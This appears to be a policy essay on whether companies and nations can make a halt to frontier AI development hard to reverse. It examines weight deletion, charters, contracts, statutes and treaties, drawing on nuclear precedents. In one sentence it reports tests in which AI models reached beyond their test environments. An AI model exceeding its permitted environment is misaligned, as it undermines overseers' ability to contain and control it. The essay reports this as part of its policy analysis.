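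South Africa faced a similar problem of proof after it gave up its nuclear weapons. It had built six bombs and begun a seventh when President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled in 1990. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but de Klerk did not reveal the programme publicly until March 1993. By then officials had destroyed the bombs' design and manufacturing records. South Africa melted down the highly enriched uranium from the bombs and kept it under international inspection.

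Inspectors then had to establish that South Africa had built no other bombs. They interviewed former staff, examined equipment and the surviving records of the dismantlement, and compared the declared uranium with the operating history of the enrichment plant. At first the figures appeared not to match, but after more work the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with what South Africa had declared.

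Shredding the records made it harder for anyone to rebuild or steal the designs, but it deprived inspectors of evidence. Similarly, if an AI developer deleted its training logs along with the weights, a restart would take longer, but inspectors would know less about which models had existed.

Inspectors in South Africa could rely on a physical limit, because a plant can produce only so much enriched uranium from a given amount of feed and enrichment work, and uranium can't be copied. Records of chip use and electricity could help inspectors estimate how many large models a developer had trained, but not how many copies of the weights it had made.

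South Africa also kept its enriched uranium, the material that had taken the most industrial effort to produce, so it could have rebuilt its fairly simple bombs without enriching any more. A developer that deletes its weights, by contrast, gives up the product of months of computing but keeps the training methods, the equipment and the people who know how to use them.

### What deletion costs

A developer that deletes its models could lose far more in revenue than it spends on retraining. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If it deleted every model that earned this money and needed six months to train replacements, it would lose about $34 billion in revenue, while the training run might cost $1 billion. It would lose less if it deleted only its newest model and kept selling older ones. But the more revenue it lost, the harder investors and customers would press it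 to retrain quickly.

Researchers would lose a model they could not fully recreate. Training involves random choices, so a second run with the same recipe would probably produce a model of similar ability but not an identical one. If the deleted model had caused an accident, investigators could no longer rerun it to find out why.

Deletion might also harm the models if they have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it is uncertain whether they do and is taking precautions. The company retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. Haggstrom does not try to settle whether AI can have experiences, but agrees that some precaution is reasonable.

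Anthropic has interviewed models about their retirement. Claude Sonnet 3.6 expressed generally neutral views, and Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with retiring. The company warns that the interview setting can bias the answers. Both models also faced retirement with their weights preserved, a milder prospect than deletion.

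## Can a company bind itself by charter, trust or contract?

A company can give someone else the legal power to stop it from resuming frontier development. But the company keeps its chips, weights and staff, so it can start again as soon as it is released from the restriction or decides to defy it. The only delay is the time it takes to get released, which depends on who has to agree.

No frontier developer has publicly used any of these devices to halt training. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that wants to resume training.

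| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can release the company | How long release takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy or pledge | Nobody directly, though lying about it can be illegal | Its own managers or board | A day |
| Charter provision needing a supermajority | Shareholders, sometimes the state attorney general | The board plus the required share of votes | A day to three months, if the vote succeeds |
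| Veto share held by an outsider | The holder | The holder | A day if the holder agrees, no limit otherwise |
| Trust that elects directors | At Anthropic, the company and large shareholders | The directors whom the trustees elect | A day, unless the trustees replace the directors |
| Contract with fixed damages | The other party | The other party, or the company by paying | A day |
| Forfeitable deposit | Whoever holds the money | The beneficiary, or the company by forfeiting | A day |
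| Agreement with a state attorney general | The attorney general, in court | The attorney general | Probably weeks to months |

### How a Delaware company amends its charter

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A Delaware charter can limit what the company does, so it could forbid training runs above a certain size. To remove the limit, the company would take four steps:

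1. The board adopts a resolution that sets out the amendment and declares it advisable.
2. The board calls a shareholder meeting with 10 to 60 days' notice. Shareholders can sign written consents instead, unless the charter forbids it.
3. Holders of a majority of all voting shares approve the amendment, or a larger majority if the charter demands one. If the amendment would harm the special rights of one class of shares, that class also votes separately.
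4. The company files a certificate with Delaware's secretary of state, and the amendment normally takes effect at once.

A private company with a few dominant shareholders can do all this in a day. A listed company must also prepare voting documents, send a draft to the federal securities regulator and contact the brokers who hold shares for clients, so the process usually takes six weeks to three months.

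A supermajority rule makes the vote harder to win, and under Delaware law the company can remove the rule only by the same supermajority. Shareholders who don't vote count as opposed. If the charter requires approval from 75 percent of all shares and holders of 80 percent vote, an amendment needs 94 percent of the votes cast. Amendments at listed companies have failed under such rules even though nearly every voter supported them.

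The threshold for amending a charter has to be higher than insiders can easily reach. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single Anthropic share, which the seven co-founders hold through a company, carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. If that includes charter amendments, the founders could pass one by themselves under a simple majority rule. They would need about a third of the remaining votes to reach a two-thirds threshold, and about four fifths to reach 90 percent.

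A company could also try to get around its charter by merging into a new company with a different one, or by selling its chips and models to an affiliate, so the provision would have to cover such deals. Delaware's legislature could still weaken the provision. Until 2020, state law required a two-thirds vote before a public benefit corporation could give up that status. The legislature repealed that rule, and an ordinary majority is now enough unless the charter requires a larger one.

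If the company broke its charter, a shareholder could ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to order it to stop. The state attorney general can also sue a company that exceeds its chartered powers, but the general public cannot. A charter limit therefore works best if at least one determined shareholder wants it to last.

### Veto shares and trusts

A company can give an outsider a special share whose holder must approve certain decisions, such as restarting a large training run. The American government obtained such a share in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. That September U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, but it dropped the plan within days of the government's objection. Here the veto kept a plant running, and a government with such a share in an AI developer might likewise use it to prevent a halt.

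A private foundation might be a more reliable holder, especially if its rules forbade it to sell the share, or to approve a restart without stated evidence of safety. But its trustees could still change their minds, and the company could offer to fund their cause.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has a less direct power. Its trustees, who cannot directly hold Anthropic stock, elect a majority of the board, but they do not run the company or decide when it trains a model. They can therefore keep cautious directors in charge. If those directors voted to end a halt, however, training could resume that day, and the trustees could only replace them afterwards.

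The trust's powers have no end date but can change, as Fortune reported. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees and the board could make most amendments by agreement, and that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It presented this override as a safeguard for an experimental design. The same override would let shareholders remove the trustees' power if the trustees used it to prolong an expensive halt.

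### Contracts that make resuming expensive

A developer could promise another party that it will not train frontier models for five years, and agree to pay a fixed sum if it breaks that promise. The other party can enforce the contract, but can also release the developer with a signature.

Delaware's courts can enforce a contract quickly when the wronged party is determined to pursue the case. Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and tried to withdraw in July. Twitter sued within days, the Court of Chancery set a trial for October, and Musk completed the purchase that month. Twitter's board had a strong reason to sue because shareholders stood to lose billions if the deal failed. A charity that had accepted a developer's promise to halt would lose much less if the developer broke it, so it would have less reason to sue.

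Contract law also limits how much a developer can bind itself to pay for breaking its commitment. American courts enforce fixed damages that reasonably estimate the other party's loss, but usually refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish. If the other party were a charity, it would struggle to show that it had lost $10 billion because the developer started a new training run.

A developer that posts a forfeitable deposit hands over the money in advance, so nobody has to collect it after a breach. A court might still treat an excessive forfeiture as a penalty. The deposit would also have to be enormous to matter to a leading developer. Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day at its third-quarter rate, so it could replace a forfeited $1 billion in less than six days. A deposit equal to six months of its revenue would be $34 billion. Even if the company kept its word, that deposit would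 cost it $1.7 billion a year if the account earned five percentage points less than the money could earn elsewhere in the business.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

The charter OpenAI published in April 2018 was a statement of principles, not a corporate charter of the kind filed in Delaware. OpenAI worried that a race in the late stages of building artificial general intelligence would leave no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it before OpenAI did, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project."

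OpenAI's promise to stop competing named no one who could enforce it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and it suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It would also decide whether a rival was close enough and safe enough. It has never publicly invoked the clause. By September 2026 it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Investors paying that price would presumably fight a decision to stop competing.

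OpenAI's legal structure looked stronger than its promise because a nonprofit board controlled the business, owed no duty to maximize investors' profits and could dismiss the chief executive. On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The episode tested whether such a board could make an unpopular decision last, although the board did not order a halt to AI development.

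By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at $86 billion. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a mostly new board.

The directors gave way because the people and money needed to build AI could move to another company, where OpenAI's rules would not apply. No court had overruled them, and nobody had amended the charter. A developer that wrote a halt into its charter would risk losing staff and money in the same way, unless its staff supported the halt or other employers were under similar limits.

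### The conditions set by Delaware and California

A state attorney general is harder to replace than a board. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware charity based in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervised how it used its assets. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After talks with both attorneys general, it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025.

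The two officials let a revised restructuring go ahead that October on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit can require precautions, including stopping the release of a model.
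- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

If OpenAI broke these terms, the attorneys general could take it to court, and neither its shareholders nor its board could waive the terms. But the attorneys general could agree to loosen them without a vote in the legislature. Both offices are elected every four years, so a company that disliked its terms could wait for a more lenient attorney general.

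The committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but OpenAI can train a model for months before releasing it. The incidents of 2026 also began before release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosures of tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. An agreement meant to keep a halt in place would also have to cover training and internal use.

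### How Anthropic gave up its promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their capabilities. Anthropic would decide whether this had happened, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic withdrew the general promise to pause and dropped the clause on deleting weights. It now expected to delay development by itself only if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. Its argument about less careful rivals setting the pace may be right, but rivals were competing in 2023 too. The company had made a promise that became harder to keep as competition grew, and it had retained the power to withdraw it.

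The policy gave staff and outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to while it lasted, and the company had to explain the change in public. But nobody outside the company could make it wait. Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model even though the policy no longer contained the old promise. The company's decisions have depended more on its leaders' views at the time than on the policy's text.

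### What Anthropic pledged in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). That same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, when he called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and the Hugging Face attack. He proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination between governments, including with China. He does not use "pacing" to mean halting training. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step.

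Embedded evaluators get access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. In October Anthropic agreed to such an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Such evaluators could reveal that a company had secretly ended a halt, but Amodei does not propose giving them the power to stop the company.

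On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which proposed federal legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes them and notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it.
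- Anthropic will not start pre-training its next model before January, and may wait longer.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse.
- It has moved technical staff to safety work, restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security problems.

Anthropic has not announced any penalty for ending these measures early, or given an outsider a veto. Amodei writes that the company hopes to "formalize" them over time. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, so the company has little reason to make a halt hard to reverse.

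The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require at first. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if the world is six model generations away from losing control of AI, the wait would add only 84 days. On the same assumption, Amodei's proposed legal minimum would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should delay unconditionally, whatever its rivals do.

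Amodei argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next one, and he says the company may lengthen the wait. But each wait expires automatically, and the company keeps the model throughout. The wait therefore slows development a little without making it harder to speed up again.

### The White House accord and its missing penalties

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. The text is about a page long, followed by signatures. According to Mascellino, it calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

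1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

None of the layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

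The accord does not name the auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). It also creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. A signatory that dropped its outside audits would therefore face criticism, and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine under the accord. The president could also release the companies informally by losing interest in it.

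Supporters see the accord as the beginning of industry standards. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways but one that leaves questions open. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start. If outside audits became normal, companies would find it harder to hide that they had restarted halted work, so the accord could support a halt made binding by other means.

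A public promise can have legal consequences even if it includes no penalty of its own. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and shareholders can sue a listed company that misleads them. Duball points out, however, that Trump left out the Commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. These laws also punish only false statements, so a company that honestly announced the end of its restraint would probably be safe from them.

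The most recent pledge, the Dumfries House Principles, sets out ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI and grew out of a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that the signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

### How California and New York hold developers to their own rules

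Two states have given some legal force to developers' own safety policies. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both place their main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a threshold that Lawfare describes as a way to spare smaller companies.

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must not make materially false statements about whether it complies. Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, or about what Anthropic takes in every eight minutes. New York's fines also reach $1 million for a first violation and can be higher for later ones.

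California could fine a developer for breaking a promise in its framework to halt training, but the developer could avoid the fine by removing the promise first. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The developer could therefore remove the promise and resume training the same day, then publish the change and its reasons up to 30 days later.

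Developers also choose which of their promises the law covers. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A framework's wording can also be vague. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording. Under SB 53, only the attorney general could have taken the matter to court.

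Liability for harm is harder for a company to escape, because the victims decide whether to sue. Duball reports that OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack. Amodei wants any federal law to leave this liability intact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. The threat of lawsuits may make a developer restart more carefully, but it does not stop a developer that expects to cause no harm from restarting.

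### Why a joint halt could break antitrust law

A rival would have the strongest reason to enforce a developer's promise to stop, because it would gain the developer's customers and lose them if the developer came back. Two rivals could therefore enforce a contract against each other better than any charity could. But American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a joint promise not to train better models could look like such an agreement. Companies that break this law risk fines of up to $100 million, their executives risk prison, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

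Developers that agreed with each other to halt AI development might violate antitrust law even if their motive was safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition was dangerous. Developers could respond that they were agreeing on a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but it is uncertain how a court would rule on a halt.

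Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Congress could grant an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act is a precedent, since it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-sponsored agreement. Medical suppliers used this provision during the Covid pandemic.

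A company that halts alone does not have this problem, but the leading developers are reluctant to do so. They would be most willing to promise to halt together with their rivals, and that promise carries the greatest legal risk.

### A renunciation with the arsenal intact

A company that writes a halt into its charter is like a nuclear power that pledges not to use or develop its weapons but keeps the weapons, the laboratories and the staff. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain made such pledges about nuclear testing, and all three stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume. It exploded a device on 1 September and dozens more that autumn.

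The Soviet Union had prepared its nuclear tests while the moratorium was still in force. The United States carried out an underground test within two weeks but needed until April 1962 to begin a new series of atmospheric tests. When all parties to a promise keep the ability to break it, the one that prepares in secret gains the most from doing so.

A charter is stronger than the nuclear test moratorium in one way, because a court can order a company to obey its charter, whereas no court could have stopped the Soviet tests. But a court would issue that order only if a shareholder or official asked for it. A charter that forbade only large training runs would also allow a halted developer to prepare to resume them, by planning experiments or improving its code.

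### What it costs a company to bind itself

A company that restricts its investors' control pays more to raise money. SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion for OpenAI in 2025, but the amount could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The nonprofit's original structure had limited investors' profits. A ban on frontier training would threaten future revenue much more directly than the profit limits did, and the company would still be paying for most of its computing contracts.

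Even a small drop in a company's valuation would cost its shareholders a lot of money. Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion, according to Basu, and each percentage point off that figure would cost shareholders $20 billion on paper. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced the 14-day wait and the delay to its next model, so investors did not visibly punish either. But both measures are short and the company can end them at will, and investors might react very differently to a ban they believed would last.

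OpenAI has accepted a different financing cost. Altman said in September that it would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private spares its directors some pressure from the stock market, but the company still has to satisfy the investors who fund it.

Directors also lose the freedom to respond to events. Suppose a charter bans large training runs, and researchers then find a much safer way to train. The directors would have to win a shareholder vote before using it, and under a 90 percent rule a small minority could block the change. They would face the same obstacle if a hostile state released a dangerous model and the company needed a stronger one for defence. A company could write exceptions for these cases into its charter, but its directors would then have to judge whether an exception applied while investors pressed them to say yes.

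## Can a nation bind itself by statute, constitution or treaty?

A nation can forbid frontier AI development by law, and companies on its territory would have to stop whether or not they agreed. But the nation can usually change its own law, so a legal ban delays a reversal only by the time it takes to win the votes for repeal or wait out a treaty's notice period. If the chips, weights and staff are still in place, training can begin as soon as the ban ends.

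### How each kind of law comes undone

A legislature can normally repeal any law that it or a predecessor enacted, even one meant to be hard to change. In 2011 the British Parliament passed an act that required a two-thirds vote in the House of Commons to call an early election. On 28 October 2019 the government failed to win two thirds. It then introduced a short bill that set an election date regardless of the act. The bill needed only an ordinary majority and became law three days after the failed vote.

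In the United States, the steps depend on the kind of law:

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What they have to do | How long it takes once they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign a new order | A day |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Pass a repeal in both houses, usually with 60 of 100 senators, and sign it | Days to months |
| Constitutional ban | Congress and the states | Win two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states | Under ten months in the only case so far |
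| Treaty | In practice, the president | Give notice and wait | Usually three to twelve months |

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government. President Trump revoked the order the day he took office in January 2025.

A president can also leave a statute in place and decline to enforce it. In 2024 Congress banned the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Three days later Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and he extended that instruction several times.

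Even a constitutional ban can end quickly once opinion turns. The United States wrote a ban on alcohol into its Constitution in 1919. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933, and enough states had ratified it by early December. Congress had already legalized weak beer in March by deciding that drinks with up to 3.2 percent alcohol were not intoxicating. A legislature could weaken a constitutional ban on frontier training in the same way if it could define "frontier model".

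The United States can leave a treaty more easily than it can join one. Joining requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. When President Carter decided in 1978 to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case without ruling on whether he needed Congress's consent. Later presidents have also withdrawn from treaties on their own.

A statute therefore restrains a company much more than it restrains the government. A government with a majority can change the law and resume within weeks, whereas a company has to persuade the legislature to change it, which may take years or never happen.

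### What followed when states left arms treaties

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state that wants to leave must give three months' notice and describe the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003, days after inspectors left its reactor site, North Korea announced that it would withdraw the next day, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice in 1993. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but the country continued its weapons programme.

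The INF Treaty on land-based missiles required six months' notice before withdrawal. The United States gave notice in February 2019, accusing Russia of building a banned missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have forbidden. The treaty allowed research on such missiles, which the United States had begun in 2017.

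Withdrawing from a treaty had a slower effect when the country had not yet built what the treaty restricted. In December 2001 the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. It began work on interceptor silos in Alaska two days after the treaty ended in June 2002, but did not install the first interceptor until July 2004.

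Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. In July 2025, worried about Russia, it gave six months' notice that it would withdraw. It was legally free to use mines again in January 2026, but it had to make or buy new ones.

### What a notice period adds

Suppose a treaty requires 12 months' notice and a nation needs six months for a large training run. If it still has its chips, it needs 18 months:

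*12 (notice) + 6 (training) = 18 months*

If it has given up its chips, needs 24 months to replace them and may not order any until it has left the treaty, it needs three and a half years:

*12 (notice) + 24 (new chips) + 6 (training) = 42 months*

If the nation may order chips during the notice period, the notice adds no delay, because the nation would be waiting for chips anyway, and the total delay falls to 30 months. A treaty that removes chips should therefore also forbid buying replacements until the notice period ends.

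These calculations assume that the nation obeys the treaty. If it ignores the notice period, a nation with chips needs only six months, while one without them still needs 30. For a nation that has chips, the notice period mainly gives other governments warning and time to change its mind or prepare a response.

### What nuclear power shows about law and demolition

Several European countries have banned or phased out nuclear power, some by law alone and some by dismantling reactors as well.

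Austria built a nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf but never switched it on. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected it in a referendum, and parliament banned nuclear power the following month. The owners kept the plant in working order until 1985, hoping parliament would lift the ban, then began selling its parts. In 1999 parliament put the ban into the constitution, so lifting it now takes two thirds of the votes in the lower house.

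Austria's ban on nuclear power had lasted two decades as an ordinary statute before it entered the constitution, so public opinion probably explains its survival better than constitutional status does. Austria also imports electricity from neighbours that run reactors. An AI developer could likewise get around a national ban by renting chips abroad, unless the law also covered its work there.

Sweden abandoned its nuclear phase-out while some of its reactors were still running. After a referendum in 1980, parliament decided to close the last reactor by 2010. From 1987 the law forbade anyone to draw up plans, calculate costs or order equipment for a new reactor in Sweden. Parliament repealed that ban in 2006. In 2010 it voted by 174 to 172 to allow replacement reactors, and it later lifted the limits on their number and location. Six of Sweden's twelve reactors still run, but the two at Barsebäck,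 which closed in 1999 and 2005, did not reopen.

Germany's parliament adopted a nuclear phase-out in 2002, postponed it in 2010 and brought it forward again in 2011, after the Fukushima accident. The last three reactors were due to close at the end of 2022. When Russia cut gas supplies that year, parliament quickly changed the law, but only to let them run until April 2023. The reactors were using up their last fuel, and new fuel would have taken about a year or more to arrive.

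The owners have since been dismantling the plants. Demolition crews blew up two cooling towers at Gundremmingen in October 2025. If parliament repealed the ban now, the owners would still have to replace the parts they have removed, train operators and obtain new licences. Some supporters of nuclear power think a few plants could still be repaired, but the owners have said they do not want to restart them.

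Dismantling facilities would probably protect an AI ban less well than it protects a ban on nuclear power, because a new reactor often takes a decade or more to build, while developers can sometimes rent chips within weeks.

### How a state could leave the draft AI treaties

Researchers have drafted AI treaties with very different exit terms. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing, possessing or using AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. Members would have to give up existing frontier models (Grok 4 took about 500 times the permitted amount). The treaty would take effect 60 days after two states had ratified it. But it would leave the chips in place and let a state leave on six months' notice, so a state could start training again six months after giving notice.

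*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, has no end date and requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During those months, the state would have to move its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips to places approved by the Executive Council, or permanently disable them. The paper reports finding no comparable exit clause in past treaties.

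A departing state that complied would have the legal right to train frontier models but not the means. But a state leaving in order to train them would have every reason to keep its chips, and with 100,000 H100s it could complete two training runs the size of Grok 4's during the notice period. The draft concedes that leaving is hard to prevent and relies on the threat of sanctions, sabotage or military strikes, which other members could still use after the state had left. This threat might work against a small country, but it is much less believable against the United States or China.

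If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text, has the same exit terms but different rules for changing the treaty:

| | Miotti | MIRI draft | If Anyone Builds It |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before leaving | 6 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Chips on leaving | The state keeps them | The state gives them up or disables them | The state gives them up or disables them |
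| Who can change the training limit | A future international agency | The inspection agency, unless the Executive Council vetoes the change | A 15-member council, by majority |
| Who can amend the treaty | No procedure | The Executive Council, by consensus | All members together |

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would at first be the council's only members, and together they could loosen the agreement for the whole world at any time. A change of government in just one of them would not be enough to loosen it.

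The related text looks harder to weaken, because every member would have to accept an amendment. But the training limit counts as a technical detail, so six votes could raise it if the head of the agency proposed the change and only the minimum ten council members attended. The same weakness let Congress legalize beer before Prohibition was repealed.

A treaty also needs a way to end when the danger has passed. Miotti would let the agency lift the cap if it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The MIRI draft suggests waiting for years of success in AI alignment research, among other conditions, but doesn't specify the details. Governments under pressure to resume could disagree about whether the evidence met either standard.

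### Bills in the US Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Grok 4's training took about 50 times that many. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face "the corporate death penalty" (Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*), which presumably means forced dissolution.

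The pause would end without another vote in Congress once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore end it early by filling the posts quickly and having the department write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Companies would keep their chips and models during the pause. Afterward, they would need a charter from the department, which would also review their plans before development and approve models before release. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent unless a later Congress repealed it.

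Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported in September that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, although some employees of leading AI companies supported it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

In March, Sanders had introduced a different kind of moratorium, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would forbid building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States. Developers could keep training in their existing data centres, but they could not add capacity in the country. Adding capacity during a long halt makes the halt easier to end.

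This moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The conditions include federal approval of AI products before release, protection for workers and a local veto over new data centres. A later Congress could repeal the act without meeting any of them. Requiring Congress to end the moratorium expressly would mainly prevent courts from concluding that some later law had ended it by accident.

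### What the United States, China and Britain have agreed

By early December 2026, governments had not agreed to anything as strict as these bills. In September Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The same week Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports. He described AI as a race that the United States was winning.

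When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Even if it were binding, it would limit how armed forces use AI but would not stop anyone from training a model.

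On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. The proposal sets out principles and does not include a halt.

The G20's most recent principles suggest that its members are not moving toward a halt. All of them, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the Carolina Principles in early September, according to the news site Forkast. The principles advise governments not to create new regulators just for AI, which both the Sanders and Casar bill and the MIRI draft would do.

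None of these agreements obliges a government to restrain AI development. They also have no notice periods, so any of the three governments could abandon its position in a day.

### What a legal ban costs a nation

A ban designed to be hard to reverse is also hard to lift in an emergency. Suppose a country outside a treaty trains a model that can launch devastating cyberattacks, and the treaty's members want a stronger model for defence. A government bound only by a statute could probably change it within days. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to loosen the rules, and a member that left lawfully would have to give up its chips first. The draft anticipates that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

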